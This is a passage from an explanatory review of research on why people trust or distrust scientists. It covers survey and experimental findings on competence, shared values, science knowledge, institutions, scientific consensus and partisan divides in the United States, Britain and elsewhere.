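- 14 points for being in touch with everyday life and "people like yourself";
- 13 points for being very concerned about the lives of ordinary people;
- 12 points for always, and not just rarely, admitting when evidence contradicts earlier claims;
- 10 points for publishing all the data instead of none.

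Competence had by far the largest effect, which seems to contradict the American ratings. One reason is that the experiment described competence in a single line but split honesty and good intentions across several. If the last four effects in the list can be added together, a scientist with the better version of all four would have a 49-point advantage over one with the worse versions.

I think variation is the more important reason. Seyd and colleagues showed every participant some scientists who did low-quality work, and participants avoided them. Outside the experiment, hardly anyone thinks that scientists are unqualified. Both results can be right, because the experiment measures how much competence matters when it is in doubt, while the ratings of the 45 occupations reflect what people already believe.

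Competence also matters more for scientists than for some other people. The other half of Seyd and colleagues' participants chose between politicians, and high-quality work gained a politician only 18 points. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust in strangers and negotiators depended on warmth, not competence. They suggest that competence matters for trust when the outcome depends on it, as when medical researchers look for a cancer drug.

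Seyd and colleagues also asked their participants about real scientists, and trust was more strongly related to the scientists' conduct than to the accuracy of their predictions. People who strongly agreed that scientists had often made wrong predictions about infections scored almost 1.9 points lower on an 11-point trust scale than people who strongly disagreed. People who thought scientists had never followed the COVID-19 rules scored more than 3.3 points lower than people who thought they nearly always had. Both comparisons are between people with extreme opinions, and neither shows that those opinions caused the difference in trust.

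When asked for their reasons, people cite competence for trusting scientists and motives for distrusting them. Bromme, Mede and colleagues (2022), in *An anchor in troubled times*, analysed telephone surveys of about 1,000 Germans each, from September 2019 and November 2020. The surveys listed three reasons for trusting scientists and three for distrusting them.

| Reason | Agreed in 2019 (%) | Agreed in 2020 (%) |
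|---|---|---|
| Trust: they are experts in their field | 67 | 71 |
| Trust: they follow rules and standards | 55 | 64 |
| Trust: they work in the public interest | 42 | 45 |
| Distrust: they often make mistakes | 20 | 17 |
| Distrust: they often adjust results to their expectations | 40 | 26 |
| Distrust: they depend strongly on their funders | 65 | 52 |

People do not always know why they trust someone, and a person who agrees that scientists are experts may be describing scientists rather than explaining their trust in them. Still, the answers fit the other evidence well. Expertise is the most common reason people give for trusting scientists, but few people cite a lack of expertise as a reason for distrusting them.

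### On the side of people like them

People can believe that scientists are benevolent but doubt that scientists share their values. For example, an immunologist may sincerely care about a child's health and put it above the parent's freedom to choose, while the parent considers that freedom more important.

Americans do seem to make this distinction. In the Annenberg survey that Lupia and colleagues describe, 81% of people agreed that scientists are competent, and 68% agreed that they are honest and that they care about others' well-being. Only 42% thought scientists share their values, but just 13% disagreed. The other 45% neither agreed nor disagreed, and many of them may not know what scientists value. While 70% called scientists trustworthy, only 42% found them likeable, so many people apparently trust scientists without finding them likeable.

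*Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026), a British survey from May 2026 by King's College London and Sense about Science, concluded that trust depends less on whether people see scientists as experts than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". That feeling varies widely between supporters of different parties. Bobby Duffy described it as a matter of "whether people feel scientists are doing good for them" (Times Higher Education, *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'*, 2026).

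Many people in the survey doubted that scientists care about the public. Research Agenda reports that 44% agreed that scientists don't care if ordinary people understand their work, while 21% disagreed. Some 29% thought scientists would sacrifice other people's well-being to advance their research, and about as many disagreed. Among people with low trust, 40% thought scientists care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, compared with one in ten people with high trust.

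It is especially hard to tell here whether the feeling that scientists are on your side causes trust or is part of it. People who distrust scientists for any reason, even because they think scientists are incompetent, are unlikely to say that scientists are on their side. People were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether the feeling came before the trust. Seyd and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that the feeling has some effect, because people more often chose scientists who were in touch with "people like yourself".

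Yet Seyd and colleagues found no sign that people need to agree with scientists about policy to trust them. They asked participants how they would weigh reducing infections against protecting the economy and against protecting personal freedom, and how they thought scientists would. The gap between the two answers was not significantly related to trust in scientists, though it was to trust in politicians. The analysis also controlled for party, fear of the virus and belief in science, which may have absorbed some of the effect of shared values. But people may also trust a scientist who disagrees with them about lockdowns, as long as they think the scientist understands how people like them live.

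People who think scientists have the wrong priorities tend to trust them less. Cologna and colleagues asked people how much priority scientists should give to four goals and how strongly they thought scientists were pursuing each one. People thought scientists were doing less than they should on public health, energy and especially poverty, and more than they should on defence and military technology. Those who saw larger shortfalls on the first three goals, or thought scientists were too focused on defence, tended to trust scientists less. Distrust could also lead people to assume that scientists have the wrong priorities.

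People may care more about benefiting from research than about having a say in it. Respondents to the King's survey could choose up to four actions that would make them trust scientists more. One of the most popular, chosen by 44%, was scientists explaining how their work improves ordinary people's lives, while only 15% chose involving the public in setting research priorities.

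## Does knowing more science make people trust scientists more?

People who know more science tend to think slightly better of it in almost every country studied. But on some politically divisive subjects, well-informed people disagree with one another more than less-informed people do. Most people trust scientists while knowing little science, so something other than knowledge must explain most of their trust.

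### The deficit model and its quiz

In the 1980s, scientists and governments in North America and Europe worried that the public was turning against science and that research budgets would suffer. Surveys showed that most people knew very little textbook science. Many scientists and officials thought people resisted technologies such as nuclear power out of ignorance and fear, and would accept them if they understood the science. Critics call this view the deficit model, and *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) sums it up as "to know science is to love it".

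To test the idea, researchers needed a measure of knowledge. In 1988, Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant and colleagues in Britain developed a quiz that researchers call the Oxford scale. Surveys still use versions of it, with statements such as these:

- The centre of the Earth is very hot. (True)
- Electrons are smaller than atoms. (True)
- All radioactivity is man-made. (False)
- Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. (False)
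- Lasers work by focusing sound waves. (False)

In the first surveys, Durant and colleagues found that only 28% of Britons and 25% of Americans knew that antibiotics do not work against viruses.

Many of the quiz's questions are too easy to separate people who know a fair amount from people who know a lot. It also tests facts that people can memorise, so someone could get full marks without knowing how anyone discovered that electrons are smaller than atoms. Allum and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think the quiz is good enough to show roughly who knows more.

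### A weak link almost everywhere

Allum and colleagues collected the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries, most of them from between 1989 and 2004. They did not rely on published results, because journals tend to favour positive findings. For each survey, they fitted the same equation:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

Across all the attitudes studied, people whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher had attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more positive on average. The difference was 0.14 for general knowledge and attitudes to science in general, but close to zero for general knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food. Even at 0.14, knowledge accounts for at most 0.14², or about 2%, of the variation in attitudes beyond what the other three variables explain.

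The link is weak but hard to dismiss. Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero to account for surveys they might have missed, and the average correlation only fell from 0.08 to 0.05.

Nearly all those surveys came from rich and middle-income countries. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 144 countries, using Wellcome's 2018 survey of about 149,000 people. The standardised estimate was 0.158, and the link was positive in every country except Morocco.

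This seems to confirm the earlier result, but the measure of knowledge was poor. Wellcome had not given people a science quiz, so Sturgis and colleagues combined three other questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, whether people had heard of vaccines, and how well they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out. The knowledgeable answer to each was "yes" or "a lot". The favourable answers to the attitude questions were similar, for example "yes" to whether scientists' work benefits people like the respondent. Someone who tends to agree with interviewers would therefore look both well informed and enthusiastic about science. Sturgis and colleagues argue that their crude measure probably made the link look weaker than it is. Random errors would do that, but a habit of saying yes would make the link look stronger. The researchers also acknowledge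 that people who like science may be more inclined to learn about it.

Both analyses measured attitudes to science, but a person can believe that science improves life without trusting scientists. Cologna and colleagues measured trust in scientists and found an even weaker link with education. Across their 68 countries, people with a tertiary education trusted scientists slightly more than other people did (β = 0.035, well under a tenth of a point on the five-point scale), and in most countries they found little or no credible evidence of a link. They also found no credible evidence that trust was higher in countries where pupils had better science scores in PISA, an international school test.

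These results don't fully rule out an effect of knowledge on trust. A law graduate may know less science than a nurse without a degree, and the pupils who took the PISA tests were not the adults who answered the survey. PISA scores were available for only 51 of the countries, too few to detect a weak link. Still, if ignorance were the main cause of distrust, education should make a larger difference than this.

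### When well-informed people disagree more

According to the deficit model, people with different politics should come closer to agreement as they learn more science. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this on climate change by asking 1,540 Americans to rate its risks from 0 to 10 and giving them a science quiz and 14 math problems. People who did better on the science quiz were very slightly less concerned about climate change (correlation −0.05).

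The relationship between scores and concern about climate change depended on people's values. Concern rose with combined scores on the quiz and the mathematical problems among "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action (r = 0.08), but fell among "hierarchical individualists", who favour social rank and dislike interference with business (r = −0.12). Egalitarian communitarians gave climate change an average risk rating of 7.4, compared with 3.15 among hierarchical individualists.

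These correlations are small compared with the gap between the groups. The standard deviation of the risk ratings was 3.4 in the whole sample. If it was about the same within each group, moving from one standard deviation below the average test score to one above would change the average ratings by

egalitarian communitarians: 2 × 0.08 × 3.4 ≈ +0.5

hierarchical individualists: 2 × −0.12 × 3.4 ≈ −0.8

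The gap would therefore widen from about 3.6 points among people with low scores to about 4.9 among people with high scores. The disagreement was already large among people who knew little, so knowledge did not create it, but knowledge did not reduce it either.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people stand to gain from their beliefs. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but it can affect their friendships. For example, a refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about global warming may lose the goodwill of colleagues. People therefore have a reason to believe what their group believes, and those who know more science and reason more skillfully are better at finding arguments for those beliefs.

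*Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) used the General Social Survey to study beliefs about six issues, which Carnegie Mellon University listed as stem cell research, the big bang, human evolution, GM foods, nanotechnology and climate change. On issues that already divided people by religion or politics, such as stem cells and evolution, more knowledgeable people were more likely to hold the views typical of their side. This was not true of GM foods, which are controversial for other reasons.

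A wider gap does not mean that education makes people less accurate overall. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research in which highly educated people were less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, although political ideology was the strongest predictor of their views.

Later studies cast more doubt on Kahan's explanation than on the pattern itself. Persson and colleagues (2021), Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) and Hutmacher and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to protect their beliefs, and largely failed to reproduce the effect. In an experiment reported in *Contested science*, participants saw evidence about climate change or nanotechnology. Only 11.9% moved further in the direction they already leaned on climate change, and 8.8% did so on nanotechnology. Polarisation was less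 likely among people who could better judge how well they had interpreted the evidence.

Other researchers, including James Druckman and Mary McGrath in 2019, argued that people may be drawing reasonable conclusions from different starting points. Someone who thinks climate scientists are dishonest has little reason to change their mind after reading more climate science. If this is right, knowledge brings people closer to scientists' views mainly when they already trust scientists. Some of Drummond and Fischhoff's results fit this explanation. Drummond told PsyPost (2017) that people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept the scientific consensus on all the issues, and that this was true of both liberals and conservatives.

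### Overrating one's own understanding

Many opponents of a technology think they understand it well, although the deficit model attributes their opposition to fear of what they do not know. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom on whether the people in charge of new genetic science can be trusted to serve society, and whether claims about the benefits of genetics are exaggerated. People with strong opinions in either direction rated their own understanding of science more highly. The correlation between strength of opinion and self-rated understanding was 0.24 for the question about trust and 0.30 for the question about exaggeration.

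Only 47 people were in the most distrustful group, so a few unusual answers could have produced this result. To check, Fonseca and colleagues drew 10,000 smaller samples with 47 people from each of the five levels of trust. A curve fitted significantly better than a straight line in every sample. Participants also answered 12 true-or-false questions about science, and only those with the most positive attitudes scored well enough to justify their confidence. Earlier studies had found the same combination of low knowledge and high confidence among strong opponents of GM food and vaccines.

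Such people do lack knowledge, as the deficit model predicts, but they may not realize it. Fonseca and colleagues give the example of someone who is sure that only GM tomatoes contain genes. That person might reasonably worry that the genes will get into anyone who eats one, much as a pesticide might. A leaflet about how genes work would have to correct this belief, and the person may see no need to read it.

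### Knowing how science works

Perhaps surveys have tested the wrong kind of knowledge. Knowing why a vaccine trial needs a control group gives a parent a reason to believe its results, but knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms does not. According to the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators*, 44% of Americans who understood the use of a control group had a great deal of confidence in scientists in 2020, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among people who could identify a scientific hypothesis, about 47% had that much confidence, compared with about 31% of those who could not.

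These gaps of 12 and 16 percentage points correspond to correlations of only about 0.12 and 0.16. These correlations are no stronger than the link between textbook facts and attitudes, and unlike the figures from Allum and colleagues, they do not control for education. On this evidence, teaching people about scientific methods would not raise trust much more than teaching them facts.

Knowing more science might still help people decide whom to trust. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read scientific claims that somebody disputed. On average, they believed a claim more if the person disputing it had a vested interest, and less if that person had relevant expertise. But only participants with higher scientific literacy responded to these differences. *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by “Survey Methods 101”* reports a similar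 result for opinion polls. After being taught about survey methods, better-educated people thought less of low-quality polls but no less of good ones. The effect of education was not significant in a stricter analysis, mainly because scientific literacy accounted for it.

The best-supported part of the deficit model is therefore fairly modest. People who know more science tend to view it slightly more favourably, and their knowledge may help them tell good sources from bad ones. Someone who learned to do this well might trust some scientists less.

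### Impressed, then forgetful

Miller estimated that about 17% of Americans were scientifically literate at the end of the 1990s, meaning roughly that they could read most of the articles in the science section of *The New York Times*. Yet since the 1970s, an average of 40% have had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. To explain this gap, *Trusting but forgetting impressive science* (Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier, 2025) suggests that people hear about impressive findings, mostly at school, and conclude that scientists must be very competent, then later forget the findings but remain impressed.

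On this account, a finding impresses people if they have no idea how they could have discovered it and have some reason to think it is true. Counting 110,201 leaves on a tree would be tedious, but everyone knows how to do it. Most people would have no idea how to measure the Milky Way, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross. They can't check that figure, but agreement among scientists gives them a reason to believe it. It is normal to forget the details later but stay impressed, just as people remember that a colleague is good at fixing computers long after they have forgotten what the colleague did to theirs.

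Pfänder and colleagues first tested whether impressive findings affect trust. They had 99 British adults read two short texts, an impressive one about either archaeology or entomology (the study of insects) and a basic one about the other field. The impressive archaeology text explained, for instance, that archaeologists can tell from ancient teeth when a child stopped drinking its mother's milk. Participants then rated how much they agreed that each text had made them see the scientists as more competent and trust the field more. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement was higher after the impressive text than after the basic one, by about 0.5 points for competence and 0.3 for trust.

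In the next experiment, 198 people read one of the impressive texts and then wrote down everything they could remember, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average they recalled only 32% of the content, although most had found all of it impressive. Pfänder and colleagues then showed 399 new participants either an original text or a version written by someone in the better half at recall. The recalled versions led to lower ratings of the scientists than the originals did, by about 0.27 points for both competence and trust. So the content people could write down a few minutes later was not enough to produce the full impression.

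These experiments provide fairly clear evidence that impressive findings make scientists seem more competent, although asking people whether a text has raised their opinion of someone encourages them to say yes. Whether the impression lasts after the facts are forgotten is much less clear. The experiment testing this was over within minutes, and people who cannot write a fact down unprompted may still recognise it. Pfänder and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how long the impressions last. A better test would measure trust again months later, when participants had forgotten nearly everything.

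The account does explain some things its rivals do not. The deficit model cannot easily explain why so many more people trust scientists than know much science. According to the alienation model, which the sociologist Gordon Gauchat described in 2011, people distrust science because they feel shut out of a world run by experts and bureaucracies. This may explain some distrust, but most people are outside the scientific elite and trust scientists anyway.

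Surveys differ on how strongly education predicts trust. Pfänder and colleagues cite surveys in which education, especially in science, was the strongest predictor, and they argue that most people learn about impressive findings at school. The 68-country survey found almost no effect of tertiary education. Both results could be right if people form their impression of scientists at school, before some of them go to university. But the alienation model also predicts more trust among educated people, because they are more likely to feel at home among experts. People may also trust scientists simply because antibiotics and telephones work, or because their parents and teachers trusted scientists. The experiments did not compare these explanations.

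Pfänder and colleagues' account is mainly about competence. Most people already believe scientists are competent, so the account is a plausible explanation of why trust is fairly high nearly everywhere. It is much less useful for explaining why two parents can disagree about whether to trust a health agency's immunologists when both think the immunologists are brilliant.

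## Do people trust individual scientists or the institutions behind them?

Few people know any scientists personally, so most have little basis for judging one scientist's character. Many philosophers and sociologists think this judgement is unnecessary because trust should rest on the process by which scientists publish their work, criticise and repeat one another's, and punish cheats. The public seems to partly agree. Most people think well of scientific methods, but some of them, especially those with less education, distrust the organisations that use them.

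### Honest results from ordinary people

According to the institutional account, parents do not have to judge whether a health agency's immunologists are honest, because an immunologist who wanted to hide a side effect would have to get false data past co-authors, reviewers, regulators and rivals who would be glad to expose the fraud.

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, asked why fraud seemed so rare in science. Some people had credited the personal virtue of scientists, but Merton found no good evidence that scientists were more moral than anyone else. He thought the explanation was that other experts could check their results, which exposed scientists to "rigorous policing". He described four norms that scientists learn by example and enforce on each other:

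- **Universalism.** Scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, religion or class of the person making it.
- **Communism.** Findings belong to everyone. Discoverers can claim recognition but not ownership, and they have a duty to publish.
- **Disinterestedness.** Scientists may be vain or ambitious, but the institution makes it in their interest to behave as if they had no stake in the result.
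- **Organized skepticism.** Scientists suspend judgement and test claims against evidence and logic, including claims that a church or a government holds sacred.

Scientists often break these norms. After 93 German scientists and scholars signed a nationalist manifesto in 1914, researchers on both sides of the war accused enemy colleagues of bias and dishonesty. Merton saw the accusations as a sign that scientists still believed in universalism, because people condemn national bias only if they think science should be free of it. But he was too optimistic in describing scientists as constantly checking one another's work. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) points out that scientists in many fields rarely repeat one another's studies.

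In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, the historian Naomi Oreskes compares scientists to plumbers. People trust plumbers because they have training, a licence and a record of fixing pipes. Scientists also have training and a good record, and tenure (a permanent university post, awarded after other scholars have assessed a person's work) serves as their licence. Any one scientist may be "stupid, venal, corrupt, or incompetent", but their colleagues protect the public by attacking claims at conferences, in peer review and when they try to build on them, so that no single person's biases decide the outcome.

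Criticism is a weak protection if all the critics have the same biases. Oreskes therefore values diversity among scientists for the sake of accuracy as well as fairness. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, looks for authors of different nationalities, races and genders. In *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes treats consensus as a crucial sign that scientists have settled a question. But according to Technology and Society's *BOOK REVIEW*, she thinks a consensus is less trustworthy the further a scientific community falls short of the ideal of diverse, open criticism.

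On the institutional account, the parent has a reason to prefer the agency to the online physician even if the physician is as clever and honest as anyone at the agency, because nobody has to review the physician's videos before they are posted.

### A process that few people see

The account may explain why science deserves trust without explaining why people trust it. The parent has never read a referee's report or watched a committee argue over trial data. As Smith points out, most people have to rely on experts to explain the process and vouch for it, so their trust in the process still depends partly on trust in particular people.

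Merton wrote that untrained people could no more check the racial theories of totalitarian governments than newspaper reports of an expanding universe. He added that the racial myths might seem more plausible because they were closer to common sense and prejudice. He thought the public respected science largely because its technologies worked. Working technologies are good evidence that science as a whole gets things right, but they are little help to a parent judging a new vaccine booster.

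One possible remedy is to teach people how science works. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that better communication is not enough, because people who lack this knowledge need more than a reminder. But some evidence suggests that teaching them may not help much. In *Science-utility and science-trust associations and how they relate to knowledge* (2021), people who knew more about how science works did not report significantly more trust in it, although they did associate science with trust more strongly on an indirect measure concerning the principles of science. The paper suggests that such knowledge may affect trust in the principles of science but not in the people doing it.

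### Trusting the method but not the university

Many people distinguish between individual scientists and the institutions behind them. Achterberg, de Koster and van der Waal (2017), in *A science confidence gap*, analysed a 2014 survey of 2,006 Americans and found that some greatly trusted scientific methods and principles but distrusted scientific institutions. This gap was larger among less educated people.

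Achterberg and colleagues traced the difference to anomie, a feeling that modern life has lost its order and meaning. Less educated people felt it more, and people who felt it tended to trust scientific institutions less and scientific methods more. Perhaps people who feel they can depend on little else are drawn to a dependable method but see a university as one more remote organisation. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that anomie came before these attitudes.

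This complicates the institutional account, because scientific methods need institutions to recruit control groups, keep records and publish results. A parent who believes in controlled trials but distrusts universities and agencies still needs someone to explain what the trials found, and may choose an online physician who also claims to follow the data. In the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues, the correlation between trust in scientific methods and trust in scientists was .473, low enough that many such people could exist.

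People may distrust scientific institutions because they take scientific ideals seriously. *Highly esteemed science*, an analysis of letters to two Dutch newspapers, found that the writers saw science as a method with strict rules, such as objectivity and verifiability, which independent universities should protect. Their distrust began when scientists seemed to break those rules. People who write to newspapers are hardly typical, but their complaints resemble the wartime accusations Merton described, in which critics of scientists appealed to the norms of science.

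The gap is more visible in some places than in others. In a survey by the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research organisation, people expressed high confidence in science as an institution, in its methods and in scientists. But only 19% trusted the conclusions that journalists draw from scientific publications, according to IO+'s *Trust in Dutch science is growing but division is increasing*. This matters because most people learn about new research from somebody other than the researchers.

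### What agreement can prove

People can see whether scientists agree without seeing how they reached their conclusions. Agreement can be informative even to someone who knows nothing about the subject or the scientists.

Suppose three strangers each name the winner of a ten-horse race, and a listener knows only that either all three watched the race or all three are guessing. The two possibilities seem equally likely. Strangers who watched are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine horses. If they answer independently, the chance that all three name the same horse is

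if they watched: 0.7³ + 9 × (0.3/9)³ ≈ 0.343

if they are guessing: 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01

The three strangers are about 34 times as likely to name the same horse if they watched the race as if they didn't. After hearing them agree, the listener should raise the probability that they watched from 50% to about 97%. The probability that the horse won also rises to about 97%, from 40% after hearing only one stranger.

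If the second and third strangers only repeat what the first one said, their answers add no evidence, and the probability that the horse won stays at 40%. A health body that only repeats what the agency says likewise adds no evidence. If a bookmaker has paid all three strangers to name a particular horse, even the first answer is no evidence that the horse won.

*How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, de Courson and Mercier, 2025) tested whether people reason this way. British participants saw answers from fictional people to questions such as the result of a game or the future of a stock. Participants knew nothing else about these people, but rated them as more accurate and more competent when their answers agreed more closely. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think a conflict of interest had biased the answers. People therefore seem to have a rough sense of when agreement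 is good evidence.

Judging the independence of real scientists is much harder. They read the same journals and train one another, so a statement signed by a thousand scientists reflects fewer than a thousand independent judgments. Diversity, which Oreskes argues for, helps because critics with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake. Some evidence suggests that people apply this reasoning to real sciences. In a representative French survey, Pfänder and Mercier found that people trusted scientists more if they thought the scientists' field was precise and its members agreed. But people who already trust a field may assume that its members agree.

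### Telling people that scientists agree

Experiments on consensus messages avoid that problem by telling a random half of participants how many scientists agree. The best-known message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. According to the "gateway" model of psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues, hearing this message first raises people's estimates of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate changes their own beliefs, which makes them more worried and more willing to support action.

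Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of the consensus much more than it changes their own beliefs. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and changed their own beliefs by 0.12. Too few of the experiments were on vaccines to draw a separate conclusion about them.

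Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested a message about the scientific consensus on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Misperceptions of the consensus fell by 0.47 standard deviations, while beliefs about climate change shifted by 0.06 to 0.10. A shift of 0.47 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile, and a shift of 0.10 to the 54th. The message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

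The large first effect is less impressive than its size implies because participants had just read the figure they were asked to estimate. The smaller effect on beliefs is more interesting because it was stronger among people with lower trust in climate scientists, who had underestimated the consensus more to begin with. This suggests that the message did not rely entirely on existing trust, since it would then have worked worst on these people.

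These experiments do not show why people change their minds. Some may reason that so many specialists are unlikely to be wrong, while others may go along with the majority. Conformity seems the weaker explanation, because someone answering an online questionnaire alone is under little social pressure. A changed belief about the climate also does not mean that people trust scientists more in general.

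### Neighbours and hospitals

People may also be influenced by how much others around them trust science. *Trust in science, social consensus and vaccine confidence* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Jackson, 2021) used answers from more than 120,000 people in 126 countries to Wellcome's 2018 survey. Among people who trusted science equally, those living in countries with higher average trust in science were more confident in vaccines.

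Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Jackson also found that the link between a person's own trust in science and their confidence in vaccines was stronger in countries where people agreed more about how trustworthy science is. For example, a parent who trusts science may be more confident in a booster if friends, teachers and the family doctor all trust science too than if half of them are sceptical.

Poor data could produce some of this pattern even if neighbours had no influence. When many people in a country misunderstand the questions or answer carelessly, their answers vary more, which looks like disagreement. Careless answers also weaken the correlation between any two questions.

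Local institutions may matter too. Gavi reports that in Wellcome's 2025 survey, 26% of people trusted science "a lot", compared with 43% of those with a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics. The gap between this group and everyone else is wider, because the 26% includes both. CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds* adds that people who trusted government less, or saw more corruption, were also less likely to trust science.

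Better hospitals might raise trust in science, since a clinic is one of the few places where most people meet anything scientific in person. A nurse who listens may improve an agency's reputation more than a leaflet would. But trust in science could equally make people think better of their hospitals. Money could also explain part of the link between views of hospitals and trust in science, since 39% of people living comfortably trusted science a lot, compared with 20% of those struggling financially, and richer people often get better care. Some respondents may also be more willing than others to answer "a lot" to any question. Wellcome's Philippa Michael said the survey shows where trust has fallen but not why.

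Cologna and colleagues found no credible correlation across countries between trust in government and trust in scientists (r = 0.138, 95% confidence interval −0.110 to 0.369). In some countries with high perceived corruption, scientists ranked much better than the government. Cologna and colleagues tentatively suggest that people there may see scientists as a trustworthy alternative to corrupt elites.

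## Why does trust in scientists divide along political lines?

Trust in scientists divides sharply by party in the United States and less sharply in Britain. In most other countries, politics makes no detectable difference. This suggests that being conservative does not in itself make people distrust scientists, and that a lot depends on what political leaders tell their followers. Some people are also suspicious of scientists because of the scientists' own politics. Others distrust academic experts as a group, whichever party they vote for.

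### The American gap

In the mid-1970s, American conservatives trusted science more than liberals or moderates did. In *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, Gauchat (2012) studied how 30,802 people answered the General Social Survey's question about trust in the leaders of the scientific community from 1974 to 2010. Trust fell reliably only among conservatives and frequent churchgoers. According to WGBH's *Study* (2012), the share of conservatives with a great deal of trust dropped from 48% in 1974 to 35% in 2010. Moderates were the least trusting group for most of that time, so people further to the right did not always trust science less.

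Conservatives' trust in scientists fell even among those with graduate degrees, and conservatives had not become less educated. The decline was also gradual, as a steady trend fitted the survey answers better than sudden drops after the elections of Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush.

On the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Dan Kahan objected that one answer to one survey question cannot measure trust in science. A conservative who moved from "a great deal" of confidence to "only some" counts as a loss in Gauchat's analysis but may still trust scientists fairly well. This is a good reason not to call conservatives "anti-science". But liberals' answers to the same question barely changed, so the two groups did move apart.

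The gap between the parties has grown much wider since April 2020, when 91% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The Republican figure fell by 22 points over the next 20 months and has hardly moved since. In October 2025, the figures were 90% and 65%, according to *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026). In the same survey, 44% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans had "a great deal" of confidence. Both groups include people who lean towards the party.

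Democrats with a university degree have more confidence in scientists than those without one, but Republicans differ little by education. Among Democrats, 56% of graduates and 37% of non-graduates have a great deal of confidence in scientists. Among Republicans, the figures are 15% and 13%.

Despite the political divide, most Republicans (76%) and Democrats (93%) think government spending on scientific research is worthwhile. In *Continuity and change in trust in scientists in the United States*, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found that Democrats thought the gap in trust between the parties was more than twice its real size, because they greatly underestimated how much Republicans trust scientists.

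### Changing minds or changing parties

A party's average trust in scientists can change without any of its supporters changing their minds. In the 1970s, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in scientists. Schulman and colleagues argue that this reversed as less trusting groups, particularly religious people and people with less education, moved towards the Republicans. James Druckman told Pearson that people with university degrees, who tend to trust scientists more, moved towards the Democrats.

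Suppose half of all voters belong to groups in which 50% have a great deal of confidence in scientists, and the other half to groups in which 30% do. If both parties draw equally on the two halves, each party's figure will be 40%. Now suppose that voters re-sort until three-quarters of one party comes from the more trusting groups and three-quarters of the other from the less trusting ones:

more trusting party: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45%

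less trusting party: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30% = 35%

A ten-point gap in trust has opened, though nobody has changed their opinion of scientists. The differences between social groups seem to be old and stable. *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA* (Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2025) found that women, Black people, rural residents, religious people and people with less education or money have trusted scientists less than their counterparts for 50 years. These groups are also less common among scientists.

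Re-sorting cannot explain the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists during the pandemic, though it is a plausible explanation for a slow drift over decades. The share of Republicans with confidence in scientists fell from 85% to 63% between April 2020 and December 2021. If nobody had joined the party or changed their mind, a fall that large would have required about 60% of its supporters to leave, all of them people with confidence in scientists. Nothing like this happened, so most of the fall must have come from Republicans who stayed in the party and lost confidence.

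### A divide that most countries lack

In Britain, the survey by Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Only 32% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, feel that scientists are on their side, compared with 50% of Conservatives, 60% of Labour supporters and 71% of Greens. The gap is wider for climate scientists. According to Times Higher Education, 84% of Green supporters have high trust in them, compared with 19% of Reform supporters.

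Other British evidence is milder. *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026) found that 13% of people thought science had a left-wing bias and 6% a right-wing one. Among Reform voters, 32% saw a left-wing bias. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a British lobby group, surveyed 4,173 adults in July 2026 and found that scientists still had strong public support despite collapsing trust in other institutions. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* (2026) adds that this support may be shallow. CaSE's *Engaging Reform UK supporters about R&D* (2026) quotes a voter who is "not against science or innovation" but wants the government to fix the basics first. Someone can object to the government's spending priorities and still trust scientists completely.

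In most countries, trust in scientists does not clearly divide along political lines. Cologna and colleagues asked people in 68 countries to place themselves on two scales, from left to right and from liberal to conservative. Trust in scientists had no credible link to the left–right scale in 41 countries, or to the liberal–conservative scale in 48. People on the right trusted scientists less in several European and North American countries, but more in some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa.

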